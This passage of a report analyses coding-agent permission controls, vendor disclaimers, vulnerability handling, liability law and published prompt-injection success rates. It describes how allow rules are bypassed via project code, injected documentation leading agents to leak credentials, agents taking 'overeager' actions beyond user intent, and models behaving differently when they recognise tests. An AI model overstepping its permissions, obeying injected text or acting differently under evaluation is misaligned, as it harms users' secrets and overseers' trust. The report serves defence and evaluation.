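A bigger problem is that an allow rule usually names a program, perhaps with its first argument, and approving a program approves everything it can do. According to the `sudo` manual, a program started by `sudo` "is free to do whatever it pleases", including running other programs. Some programs exist to run others. Anthropic gives the example of environment runners, which set up a project's tools and then execute whatever command follows. A broad rule that allows such a runner allows every command the agent puts after it, so Anthropic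 tells users to write a separate rule for each inner command.

Programming tools are harder to deal with because the code they run is in the project's files. Gregory's *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All* examines the commands that engineers at the software company Formal wanted Claude Code to run without asking, which were for building the code, testing it and checking its style. Each of these tools can execute code from the project or its configuration. Their developers assumed that this code was written by a programmer who could be trusted. An agent that may both edit the files and run the tools can run any code it can write.

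On the laptop, the developer put `npm test` on the allow list and lets the agent edit the project. Each permission seems reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent write a program and run it without asking for approval, using no command that looks unusual. The developer could remove the danger by requiring approval for every edit to a file that the tests might run, but that covers most of the project and would add more prompts than the allow list removes. Some development servers run edited code as soon as the agent saves it, so there is no shell command for a rule to match.

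An allow rule that a user writes to save time can remove a stronger control as well as skip an approval question. In one of the eight products, Li found that commands matching the allow rules ran outside the operating system's sandbox, even though the user had chosen a read-only sandbox. The sandbox alone prevented every lasting file change in the 55 cases, but 39 got through when the allow rules were added.

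None of this applies in the same way to allowlists of network destinations, which a proxy or firewall enforces on the connection itself.

### Restricting the language or watching the effects

There are two ways around this limit, and researchers have tried both. One is to accept only commands simple enough for a checker to decide in advance. Li's gate, ShellPlan, accepts a strict subset of Bash and translates each command once into a structured plan. It checks the plan against a description of which options each program may receive, then starts the programs directly from the plan. The shell never parses the text again, so no second reading can differ from the one ShellPlan checked. ShellPlan sends anything outside the subset to the user.

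Li proves a guarantee for this design that holds even if the attacker controls everything the agent reads and every file in the project. It assumes that the programs and settings outside the project are trustworthy, and that the 20 or so programs with descriptions behave as described. Under those assumptions, an approved plan can start only the programs that ShellPlan has checked, apart from helpers that the trusted settings call for. It can change only permitted files, with small exceptions such as temporary files for sorting.

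The guarantee is narrow. It excludes `npm` and other programs that run project code, for the reason Gregory gives. It limits which programs start and which files change, but not which files a program reads, so it would not keep `.env` private. ShellPlan let through none of 4,174 commands with forbidden effects, but in a test with ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with it and 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the difference, and the six most capable models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. Rice's theorem still allows a checker like ShellPlan to be safe if it refuses enough commands, and such a checker can refuse fewer if people first describe the programs in detail.

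The other option is to judge a command by its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in a sandboxed copy of the machine's state, records the effects and passes a report of them to a model for approval. If the model refuses, Caper undoes the changes. This establishes which files a command changed in that run, but the model that judges whether the changes are acceptable can still be wrong.

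Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues designed, also holds back file changes until a command has finished. It then applies them automatically if fixed rules allow it, and otherwise asks the user. Nobody can take back information once a server has received it, so Flowsh must check each network request before it leaves the machine, using what the command has read up to that point. Neither system relies on predicting a command's effects from its text, and both need a sandbox to hold those effects back until a decision is made.

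### What text rules are still good for

A text rule cannot guarantee an outcome, but it can still help prevent the harm that agents do by accident. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe deny patterns as "guardrails against accidents, not security against a determined subprocess". A model that is about to print `.env` by mistake will probably use one of the usual commands, because it has no reason to avoid them.

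Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 accidental attempts to print the file use a command on the deny list. The rule stops 95% of these accidents, which is very effective for one line of configuration. But that figure depends on how the model usually behaves, and an attacker tries to make it behave differently. An attacker who has read the list will choose a command that isn't on it every time, and the rule will stop none of those attempts.

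Even for accidents, the share that a rule prevents is uncertain. Gregory expects an agent to produce an obvious command more often than a roundabout one with the same effect, but has found no good way to measure the difference. The share of accidents prevented may also be smaller than the share of first attempts blocked, because a persistent model may try another route when the harness refuses the first.

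Allow rules also save the user from answering questions about routine commands, which leaves more attention for unusual ones. UT Austin advises students to add these rules one at a time, when a prompt has become annoying and they can explain why it is safe to skip. The instructor's own settings are much looser, allowing every shell command without asking except for about 20 well-known destructive commands, which they deny. The instructor accepts this risk because important work is already saved on another server and every change is reviewed, but tells students not to start this way. These precautions limit the damage from a deleted file, but they cannot make a leaked key secret again.

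Rules also record what people want. Anthropic lets a team keep its rules with the project's code, so every developer receives them. A new colleague who finds a rule against reading `.env` learns that the file is sensitive, even if the rule is easy to bypass. An administrator can use the same rule to decide which files the agent's account should not have permission to open.

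## Why vendors disclaim guarantees, and when a disclaimer is fair

Several vendors of coding agents now tell users not to rely on text rules or classifiers for security. These disclaimers are often accurate, since a text rule cannot guarantee an outcome. But the vendor also chose to ship the control, wrote its description and decided whether to turn it on by default. A developer who has put `.env` on a deny list needs to know how much of the expected protection the vendor is disclaiming and whether it offers anything stronger.

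### What the vendors wrote

Anthropic disclaims Claude Code's deny rules for shell commands. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has disclaimed its allowlist since at least October 2025. Later versions of Cursor's *Agent Security* repeated the warning, and its *Run Modes* extended it to a classifier. *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, has a similar warning for its coding agent, CoCo. Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* once had one for Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal.

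| Text online in | Vendor | Control | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Google | List of excluded shell commands | "not a security mechanism" |
| October 2025 | Cursor | Allowlist | "do not consider it to be a security control" |
| May 2026 | Cursor | Allowlist | "not a security guarantee" |
| July 2026 | Cursor | Auto-review, which includes a classifier | "not a security boundary" |
| September 2026 | Cursor | Allowlist and Auto-review | "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary" |
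| October 2026 | Anthropic | Deny and ask rules for shell commands | "isn't a security boundary around the program" |
| December 2026 | Snowflake | Auto mode, which includes a classifier | "isn't a security boundary" |

Cursor's three descriptions of its allowlist do not mean the same thing. Users should ignore a feature when they plan their security if it is not a security control, but one that is merely not guaranteed to work may still lower the risk. The September wording is vaguer because Cursor does not define a "hard" boundary.

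Cursor also changed its warning about bypasses, from "may be possible" in October 2025 to "are possible" by May 2026. Two bypasses became public between those dates. In September Cursor no longer mentioned bypasses in this document. It had also dropped a warning against "Run Everything", the mode that runs every tool call without asking, although in July its guide to the modes had described that mode as a choice for users who accept the risk.

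The history of Google's disclaimer is easier to follow because the Gemini CLI project is public. On 29 June 2025 Google added the option to exclude particular shell commands and, in the same change, the warning. Google explained that the exclusions used "simple string matching" and were easy to bypass, and recommended listing the permitted commands instead. The warning was still in the documentation in November 2025. It is missing from a copy of Google's documentation that another project distributed in May 2026, and from Google's own August 2026 version.

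Google gives no reason for the removal there. It may have been an accident, because in both later versions a passage about which list takes precedence loses its example and runs straight into a description of unrelated terminal settings. In November the same document described the checks as "designed to be secure and flexible" and warned that the exclusions were not a security mechanism. By August, users saw only the reassuring description.

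Google now discourages the old exclusion list and refers users to the rules in its *Policy engine*. The new rules are stricter in some respects. For example, Gemini CLI normally asks for confirmation when a command redirects its output, even if a rule would allow the command. But rules for shell commands still match the beginning of the text or a pattern within it, so the reason for the old warning remains, although the documentation for the new rules has no similar warning.

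Vendors revise their positive claims as well. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Code could write only inside the folder where it was started, "creating a clear security boundary". By August Anthropic had changed this to a "working directory boundary" that applies in Manual mode, where the user answers approval questions. The new claim is narrower but more useful, because it includes a condition users can check on their own machines.

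### Reasons for disclaiming

The simplest reason to disclaim a guarantee is that it would be false. Cursor explains that its classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked, and Snowflake describes its classifier's decisions as "probabilistic". Google gave a similar explanation about string matching. These explanations help users more than a bare statement that something is not a boundary, because they show what kind of failure to expect.

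A disclaimer is also easier to judge when the reader knows which attacker the vendor has in mind. Google's *Gemini CLI for the Enterprise* warned administrators in 2025 that company-wide settings were not "a foolproof security boundary", since a determined user with enough privileges on the machine might get around them. That warning covers an employee who wants to escape the company's rules, but not whether the same settings would hold against a web page that manipulates the agent of an employee who follows the rules.

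A second reason is that a guarantee would create work for the vendor. If a vendor called its text rules a boundary in Microsoft's sense, it would be promising to fix every bypass. Li's count of public advisories suggests how much work that could be, and a single fix can take a long time. The AI security company HiddenLayer reported a flaw in Cursor's allowlist on 29 July 2025 and received confirmation of a fix on 5 November, 99 days later (*Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2025).

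Cursor's general promise about repairs also became weaker. In October 2025 it promised to acknowledge reports within five business days, address them as soon as it could and publish advisories about them. By May 2026 *Agent Security* contained only the promise to acknowledge reports and a promise to email users about critical incidents. Cursor may still follow the old practice, but *Agent Security* no longer commits it to doing so.

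Vendors may also disclaim guarantees to limit their legal liability, though none of these vendors mentions this in the documentation discussed here. A customer who has lost money can use a written promise as evidence. However, software companies usually limit liability in their licence terms, and a technical manual would be an odd place to do it.

Finally, a disclaimer can direct users to a stronger control. In its reply to HiddenLayer, Cursor called the allowlist "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox. Anthropic likewise refers users to its own sandbox.

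What vendors choose to disclaim gives some evidence about which of these reasons matter most. A vendor that mainly feared liability would have reason to disclaim everything, including its sandbox. But Cursor makes fairly definite claims about its sandbox, such as that a command inside it cannot write outside approved paths. This suggests that the technical weakness of text rules and classifiers explains much of the wording of the disclaimers. Snowflake is more cautious and describes even its optional terminal sandbox as "a defense-in-depth measure".

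### Whether a bypass is still a vulnerability

The CVE Program runs a public catalogue that gives known security flaws an identifier, so that administrators can find out which versions of a product are affected. In January 2026 it added *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), which describes a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to get past Cursor's allowlist without the user's approval. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. Cursor had already said that it did not consider the allowlist a security control, but it still published an advisory, which the entry cites, and fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

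One answer is that this should not count as a vulnerability, because a vulnerability is a failure to keep a security promise and Cursor had made none. Microsoft takes a similar view of defence-in-depth features in Windows. If every bypass of a text rule gets an identifier and a fix, users may also conclude that the latest version is safe, when it probably has another bypass that no one has found yet. Engineers who spend months repairing an allowlist also have less time to work on the sandbox.

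The opposite view is that these flaws belong in the catalogue because of what can happen to the user. Someone who sets up an allowlist expects the product to ask before it runs anything else. If an attacker can avoid the question, they can run commands on that person's machine, whatever the manual says. Administrators need to know which versions are affected, and they can find this in a catalogue entry. The usual severity scores also don't depend on whether the vendor promised anything. HiddenLayer gave a score of 9.8 to the allowlist flaw it reported, although the two scores are not directly comparable because they use different versions of the scoring system.

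The second answer is more convincing for flaws like this one, because even a disclaimed control has a specification. Cursor's allowlist is supposed to run listed actions and ask for approval before running others. The catalogue entry describes unlisted commands that ran without approval, so the software did not work as its designers intended, and a programmer can fix it. If a user allows a program and it then does something harmful that it was built to be able to do, the allowlist has worked as specified, and no repair to its matching would help. The disclaimer is a good answer to a complaint about harm from an allowed program, but a poor one to a report that unlisted commands ran without approval.

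Vendors mostly behave as if they accept this distinction. Cursor thanked HiddenLayer and fixed the flaw while repeating that the allowlist was not a boundary. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), Claude Code in some situations did not strictly enforce rules that denied access to particular files. That flaw also received an identifier, and Anthropic fixed it despite having said that a deny rule is not a boundary around a program.

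Google went further in an advisory for Gemini CLI, reproduced by the security company Miggo. The advisory recommends a strict allowlist for automated jobs that process problem reports from the public. Before version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI did not apply the allowlist in its most permissive mode. The Hacker News (2026) reported the maximum severity score, 10.0, but that score also reflects a second flaw fixed in the same update, which let outsiders supply the agent's configuration. When a vendor recommends a control for input from strangers, it is asking users to rely on that control against attackers, so it is reasonable to treat a failure of the control as a vulnerability.

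### Tests of fairness

A disclaimer can be true and still unfair, for example if users see it only after an accident or if the product is set up to depend on the control anyway. Four conditions make it fairer:

1. The disclaimer appears where the user switches the control on.
2. It names a stronger control that the user can actually use.
3. The default settings do not depend on the disclaimed control.
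4. The vendor's other descriptions of the product agree with it.

The placement of a disclaimer matters because many people change a setting without reading the manual. Visual Studio Code places its disclaimer well, in the dialog for automatic approval of terminal commands, but the dialog's phrase "best effort" does not tell the user much. In *Explicitly call out somewhere the limitations of terminal auto approve*, Tyriar asked for documentation to explain it, noting that the software may fail to detect commands inside other commands and that the feature assumes the agent's output is not malicious. A user who does not know about that assumption could easily switch the feature on while the agent reads web pages.

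Anthropic states early in its guide to permissions that deny rules "prevent Claude Code from using the specified tool". The warning about different forms of the same program comes much later, in a detailed section on shell commands, so a developer who copies a rule from the first part may never reach it. The approval dialog can also offer to switch to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, so a user can make that change while deciding on a single command. Claude Code does take some care with saved rules, offering to remember an approval only when the dialog can show everything the new rule would allow.

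Snowflake puts its warning in the section on auto mode, just before the instructions for turning it on. But the setting applies to the whole machine, so a user who reads the warning and accepts the risk for a harmless experiment also turns on auto mode for every other project there.

The stronger alternative has to be available to the user who reads the disclaimer. When Cursor recommended its sandbox in 2025, it offered one only on macOS and was still working on versions for Linux and Windows. Users on those systems learned why the allowlist was inadequate but got no replacement from Cursor. By July 2026, Cursor had also documented a sandbox for Linux. It needs a fairly recent kernel, and on older ones Cursor asks for approval instead.

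The alternative also has to be meaningfully stronger. Google recommended an allowlist in place of its exclusion list, and its enterprise guide still calls allowlisting the most secure way to restrict tools. An allowlist is usually safer, but it is still a text rule. Further down, the same guide gives administrators the better option of forcing all tools to run in a container. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* more directly recommends development containers, especially for the mode in which GitLab's agent approves its own tool calls.

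Snowflake comes closest to meeting the condition about defaults. Auto mode is optional, and the company advises customers not to make it their only control in sensitive environments. Deny rules, settings managed by administrators and the database's own access controls still apply when it is on. If the classifier fails or takes too long, the user gets the ordinary approval dialog.

Cursor's position is harder to judge. It made Auto-review the recommended default on 29 May 2026, while stating in the same guide that Auto-review is not a security boundary. In that mode, actions on the allowlist run at once, and other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can. The remaining calls go to a classifier, including commands that need to write outside the project or use special privileges. A fallible classifier therefore screens some of the most dangerous commands.

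Other protections reduce this problem. Cursor has separate settings that can require approval before the agent deletes a file or changes one outside the project. The guide also says that Cursor asks for approval when a command runs outside the sandbox, which seems to conflict with sending such commands to the classifier. The September version of *Agent Security* still states that terminal commands need approval by default. Users would have to test their own installation to find out which description applies.

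The last condition is that the vendor's other claims should not mislead readers about how much protection the tool gives. Cursor calls Auto-review "the safest useful setup for most people", which may be true compared with a user who approves everything, but a quick reader will remember the word "safest". The code editor Zed has "built-in security rules" against a few destructive commands, which its vendor says "cannot be overridden". In context, this means that a user's other rules cannot take priority over them, but the wording makes it easy to miss that an agent may still be able to cause the same damage another way.

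Snowflake's warning about prompt injection has a similar problem. It contrasts the mode that skips all approvals with the default mode, where "you'd see the prompt and reject it". This fairly describes what the software shows the user, but the prediction that the user would reject the prompt conflicts with how rarely users refuse permission prompts. The documentation disclaims the classifier but treats human attention as dependable.

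### What a disclaimer cannot do in law

A sentence in a manual is not automatically part of a contract. Even if a business accepts licence terms that limit the vendor's liability, those terms do not normally bind people who never agreed to them, such as the business's own customers whose records a thief reaches with a leaked database key. The law often lets businesses divide the risk between themselves largely as they like, but it is stricter when the injured person is a consumer.

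The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even without carelessness, and it expressly treats software as a product. Free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially is exempt. Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person by contract.

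A warning still has some influence, because courts judge whether a product is defective partly by how the manufacturer presented it and what use was foreseeable. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider its failure to do so. That could matter for a company that sells a separate tool for restraining agents and then disclaims the tool's main function. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability just because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

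However, the directive would not help the developer's employer recover the cost of the leaked keys, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover financial loss alone or a breach of privacy. A private user whose agent permanently deleted family photographs would have a better case, but would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss.

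The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks, including those arising from foreseeable misuse. Many vendors of commercial coding agents will therefore have to provide some version of the disclaimers they now give voluntarily.

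Under the Act, manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and deal with vulnerabilities without delay during a stated support period, in addition to informing users. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition does not depend on what the manufacturer promised, so a vendor would find it hard to argue that a flaw in an allowlist falls outside the law because the manual calls the allowlist best effort. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours.

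The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. In November 2024 it brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and other buildings. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing.

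Evolv agreed to a settlement that barred it from misrepresenting what its scanners could do and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv sold to organisations, so the case is relevant to vendors that sell agents to companies. The FTC has held since 1983 that accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A vendor that advertised an agent as unable to leak secrets could therefore face a complaint even if its manual described the deny list accurately. Because Evolv settled, no court decided how much a technical disclaimer would have protected it.

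## What measured failure rates show about classifiers and trained resistance

Snowflake and Cursor disclaim their classifiers because a classifier sometimes allows an action it should have blocked. AI companies now publish measured failure rates for classifiers and for models trained to resist prompt injection, and these rates vary widely. In its September 2026 system card (a report of a model's test results) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time in one test and 56.87% in another. Both figures can be accurate, because a success rate depends on the attacks in the test as well as on the model.

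### How a classifier decides

A classifier gives its input a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how much a passage resembles an injected instruction. Software then blocks or flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. To build the classifier, developers collect examples labelled harmless or harmful, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The scores therefore depend on those examples rather than on a written rule for what counts as an injection.

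Some harmless inputs score higher than some harmful ones. For example, documentation that tells readers how to set up cloud credentials can score higher than a careful attack that looks like documentation. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary work, and only a threshold that blocks everything is certain to catch every attack.

Claude Code's auto mode, which had become the product's default by September 2026, shows this trade-off. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, and so misses about 17%. According to Anthropic, it also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are overeager. Auto mode would stop about eight of them, miss two, and block about 40 harmless actions. Five out of six blocks would then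 be mistakes, even though auto mode blocks very few of the harmless actions.

The 83% applies to a model that oversteps on its own. The developer cannot use it to estimate how many commands auto mode would catch if an attacker had written them to look like part of the task.

### How developers train resistance

Developers also train the agent's model to ignore injected instructions. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to give more weight to text marked as coming from a trusted source. For example, developers can write conversations in which a web page contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and reward the model when it continues the user's task.

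This training changes probabilities. For an input x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. Let q(x) be the total probability of the responses that carry out the attacker's instruction. Training lowers the average of q(x) over the training examples. A guarantee would require something much stronger:

> For every input x that an attacker could write, q(x) = 0.

A low average does not establish this, because an attacker can write inputs unlike any of the training examples. Language models also normally give every next token some probability, however small, and the software that runs them usually picks among the likely tokens at random. The same attack can therefore fail once and succeed the next time.

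The attack success rate in a test is an average of q(x) over the attacks the testers used, so it can be very low even when q(x) is close to 1 for a particular attack. In the February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic employee ran a colleague's malicious prompt. Anthropic tried that prompt 25 times, and Claude sent off the credentials 24 times. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user intends, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect when the instructions came from the user.

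### Results for coding, computer use and browsing

The 0.1% figure for Fable 5.1 comes from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks, covering 37 scenarios, from public competitions that Gray Swan runs in which people try to manipulate agents. Gray Swan favoured attacks that worked on several models. An attack counts as successful if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data or making an unintended payment.

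According to Anthropic, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 rose from 0.1% with one attempt to 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical desktop. No attack succeeded in the scenarios where the agent only called text-based tools. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

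Other companies' models did worse on the same benchmark. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against injection, which makes their results more impressive. However, the benchmark uses attacks from competitions that targeted particular models, and models do worse against attacks designed for them. Anthropic left the targeted models out of its comparison to reduce this problem.

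Differences between settings were even larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A company that read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the same model operate a desktop.

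The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic explained in September that its testers develop browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then use them on newer ones. This makes the result less reassuring, because testers don't change the attacks after seeing how Opus 5 responds. Anthropic added that these attacks still succeed against recent models that lack the additional safeguards.

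OpenAI's results also depend on how an attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for direct injection against GPT-5.6 and higher ones for attacks that came through tools and outside content. These results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because companies choose different tasks and attackers. Syed and colleagues similarly warn about comparing defences that act at different points in an agent.

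### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on another Gray Swan benchmark, rising to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker responds to earlier failures. These figures are too imprecise to show how the attempts depend on each other. If attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of exactly 0.1% would give a success rate of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, after 100 attempts, which is higher than the reported result. But the 0.1% may be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9%, and the reported result is within that range.

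Two hypothetical cases show why this matters. In the first, every scenario is equally hard, and each attempt has a 0.055% chance of succeeding. In the second, 90% of scenarios are completely safe, and each attempt in the remaining 10% has a 1% chance of succeeding.

| Chance of at least one success | All scenarios equally hard | One scenario in ten vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 attempt | 0.055% | 0.1% |
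| After 100 attempts | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| After 1,000 attempts | 42% | 10% |

After rounding, both cases roughly match the published result, but they would call for different responses. If all scenarios are equally hard to attack, limiting the number of attempts helps every user. If one in ten is vulnerable, most users are safe even without a limit, and the rest need to find out what makes their situation dangerous.

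The figures for an older model show more clearly that repeated attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Rounding cannot explain the gap between 63% and 99%. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much harder than others, so an attacker who had already failed many times was probably facing a hard one.

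An attacker can also make many attempts without returning to the same target. Anthropic notes that someone can send a single malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million attempts produce about a thousand successes. In the running example, the attacker edits the documentation page once, and each coding agent that reads it gives the attacker another attempt.

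These attempts are unlikely to be independent, because they all use the same text. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every attack works on one agent in a thousand, or that one attack in a thousand works on almost every agent. The second case is worse if the attacker can buy access to the same model, test attacks privately and publish only the one that works.

### What a test with no failures shows

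A model that never fails in testing may still have a true failure rate above zero. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 of 300 independent trials about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate, at 95% confidence.

The bound for n trials is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent random samples of the situations an agent will face, the result for Opus 5 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. To show that a rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million attacks without a success.

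Failure rates based on only a few successful attacks are similarly uncertain. Anthropic describes 7,124 runs of Gray Swan's benchmark for Fable 5.1, in which five attacks succeeded. That is a rate of 0.07%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. Over a million attempts, that range corresponds to between about 200 and 1,600 successful attacks.

These bounds account only for chance. They assume that the attacks in the test are a random sample of those the agent will meet, but attackers do not choose at random. More trials with the same kind of attack narrow the interval but do not make it more relevant to a new kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar warning about alignment tests, which concern the model's own conduct: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

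### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks tends to make a defence look better than it is. The attacks were written before the defence, so none of them exploits its particular weaknesses. A new model trained on similar examples may learn to recognise that style of attack without becoming much better at resisting others. A real attacker would also reword an attack that failed, which a fixed test does not do.

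Updating a benchmark's test set can change a model's score considerably. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported that the attack success rate against the model on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, based on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also started to include cases in which another classifier passed the request to an older model, but it found that this did not make the results worse.

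Adaptive testing lets the attacker learn from the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could overcome most of the published defences they tried, including many that had shown almost no failures in their original tests.

Anthropic uses an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan develops using search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then had it make 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The last column shows the rates with Anthropic's injection probes added, which are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

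| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios because the attacker had improved. The models' ranking also changed, with Opus 5 more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the earlier version of Shade but less resistant to the stronger one. Testing with a fairly weak attacker can therefore mislead a buyer about how safe each model is and which of the two is safer.

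The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those against Sonnet 5. Users therefore can't assume that a classifier will stop the same share of attacks on one model as on another. Even with the probes, Shade succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5. It had 200 attempts at each scenario, so reducing the success rate per attempt to 18% was far from enough to prevent a successful attack.

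The results for Fable 5.1 mostly describe a different model, because a classifier that screens for hacking passes some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, it passed on about 64% of requests, including all the successful attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The rule of three would put the true rate at no more than about 0.1%, but these requests were not a random sample. The classifier had already removed the requests it flagged, which may have included the most effective attacks. The overall rate is more relevant to users because an attacker faces the whole product.

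Anthropic describes the test with the stronger Shade as highly permissive and does not treat its results as a forecast. Shade had practised on the exact scenarios in the test, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how a target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may attract attention. This caution is reasonable for an agent that a company runs internally and outsiders cannot inspect. It is less convincing for a coding agent that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise unnoticed on their own copy. The attacker still would not know the details of the developer's project, but may not need them if many projects keep keys in a file with the same name.

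Tests can also differ from ordinary use because the model recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from behavioural audits. Those audits covered the model's general conduct, not prompt injection. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct for it. If a model is more suspicious of strange instructions during a test, its measured resistance will be too high.

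### Whether agents will always be open to injection

Some researchers doubt that better training will ever close the gap. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents may always be open to prompt injection, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved. The difficulties that David C and Christodorescu and colleagues describe support one version of this argument:

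1. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and has no reliable way to separate them.
2. A useful agent has to change what it does because of what it reads.
3. Whether a change is appropriate depends on facts that the agent often cannot check, such as who wrote the text and what the user would want.
4. An attacker can write text that makes a harmful change look appropriate.

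If all four premises are true, some text will always be able to make a useful agent do what an attacker wants.

The first premise may be temporary. Syed and colleagues describe poor separation of instructions and data as a weakness of current models, and researchers may find a design that fixes it. But the argument does not depend entirely on this premise. An agent that could perfectly identify which words came from the documentation page would still have to decide whether to follow the page's advice to change a setting, and the reason given for the change could be false. People have the same problem. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the prompt from the February exercise would have done the same thing as Claude.

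The second premise is easier to avoid. For example, a program that only counts the words on a page does not need to change its plans because of anything written there. The more an agent's actions are fixed in advance, the less an attacker can influence them, but the agent can also do less of the work people want agents for. Some designs fix part of the plan this way and can prove limits on what injected text can do.

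The best reply to this argument is that, although a successful attack exists, finding it may take an impractical amount of effort. Every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it, but people still rely on passwords because guessing a long random one would take too many attempts. If training made successful injections equally hard to find, an agent could be open to attack in principle and still safe enough for most work. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two successive models on Gray Swan's benchmark is some evidence that training can help.

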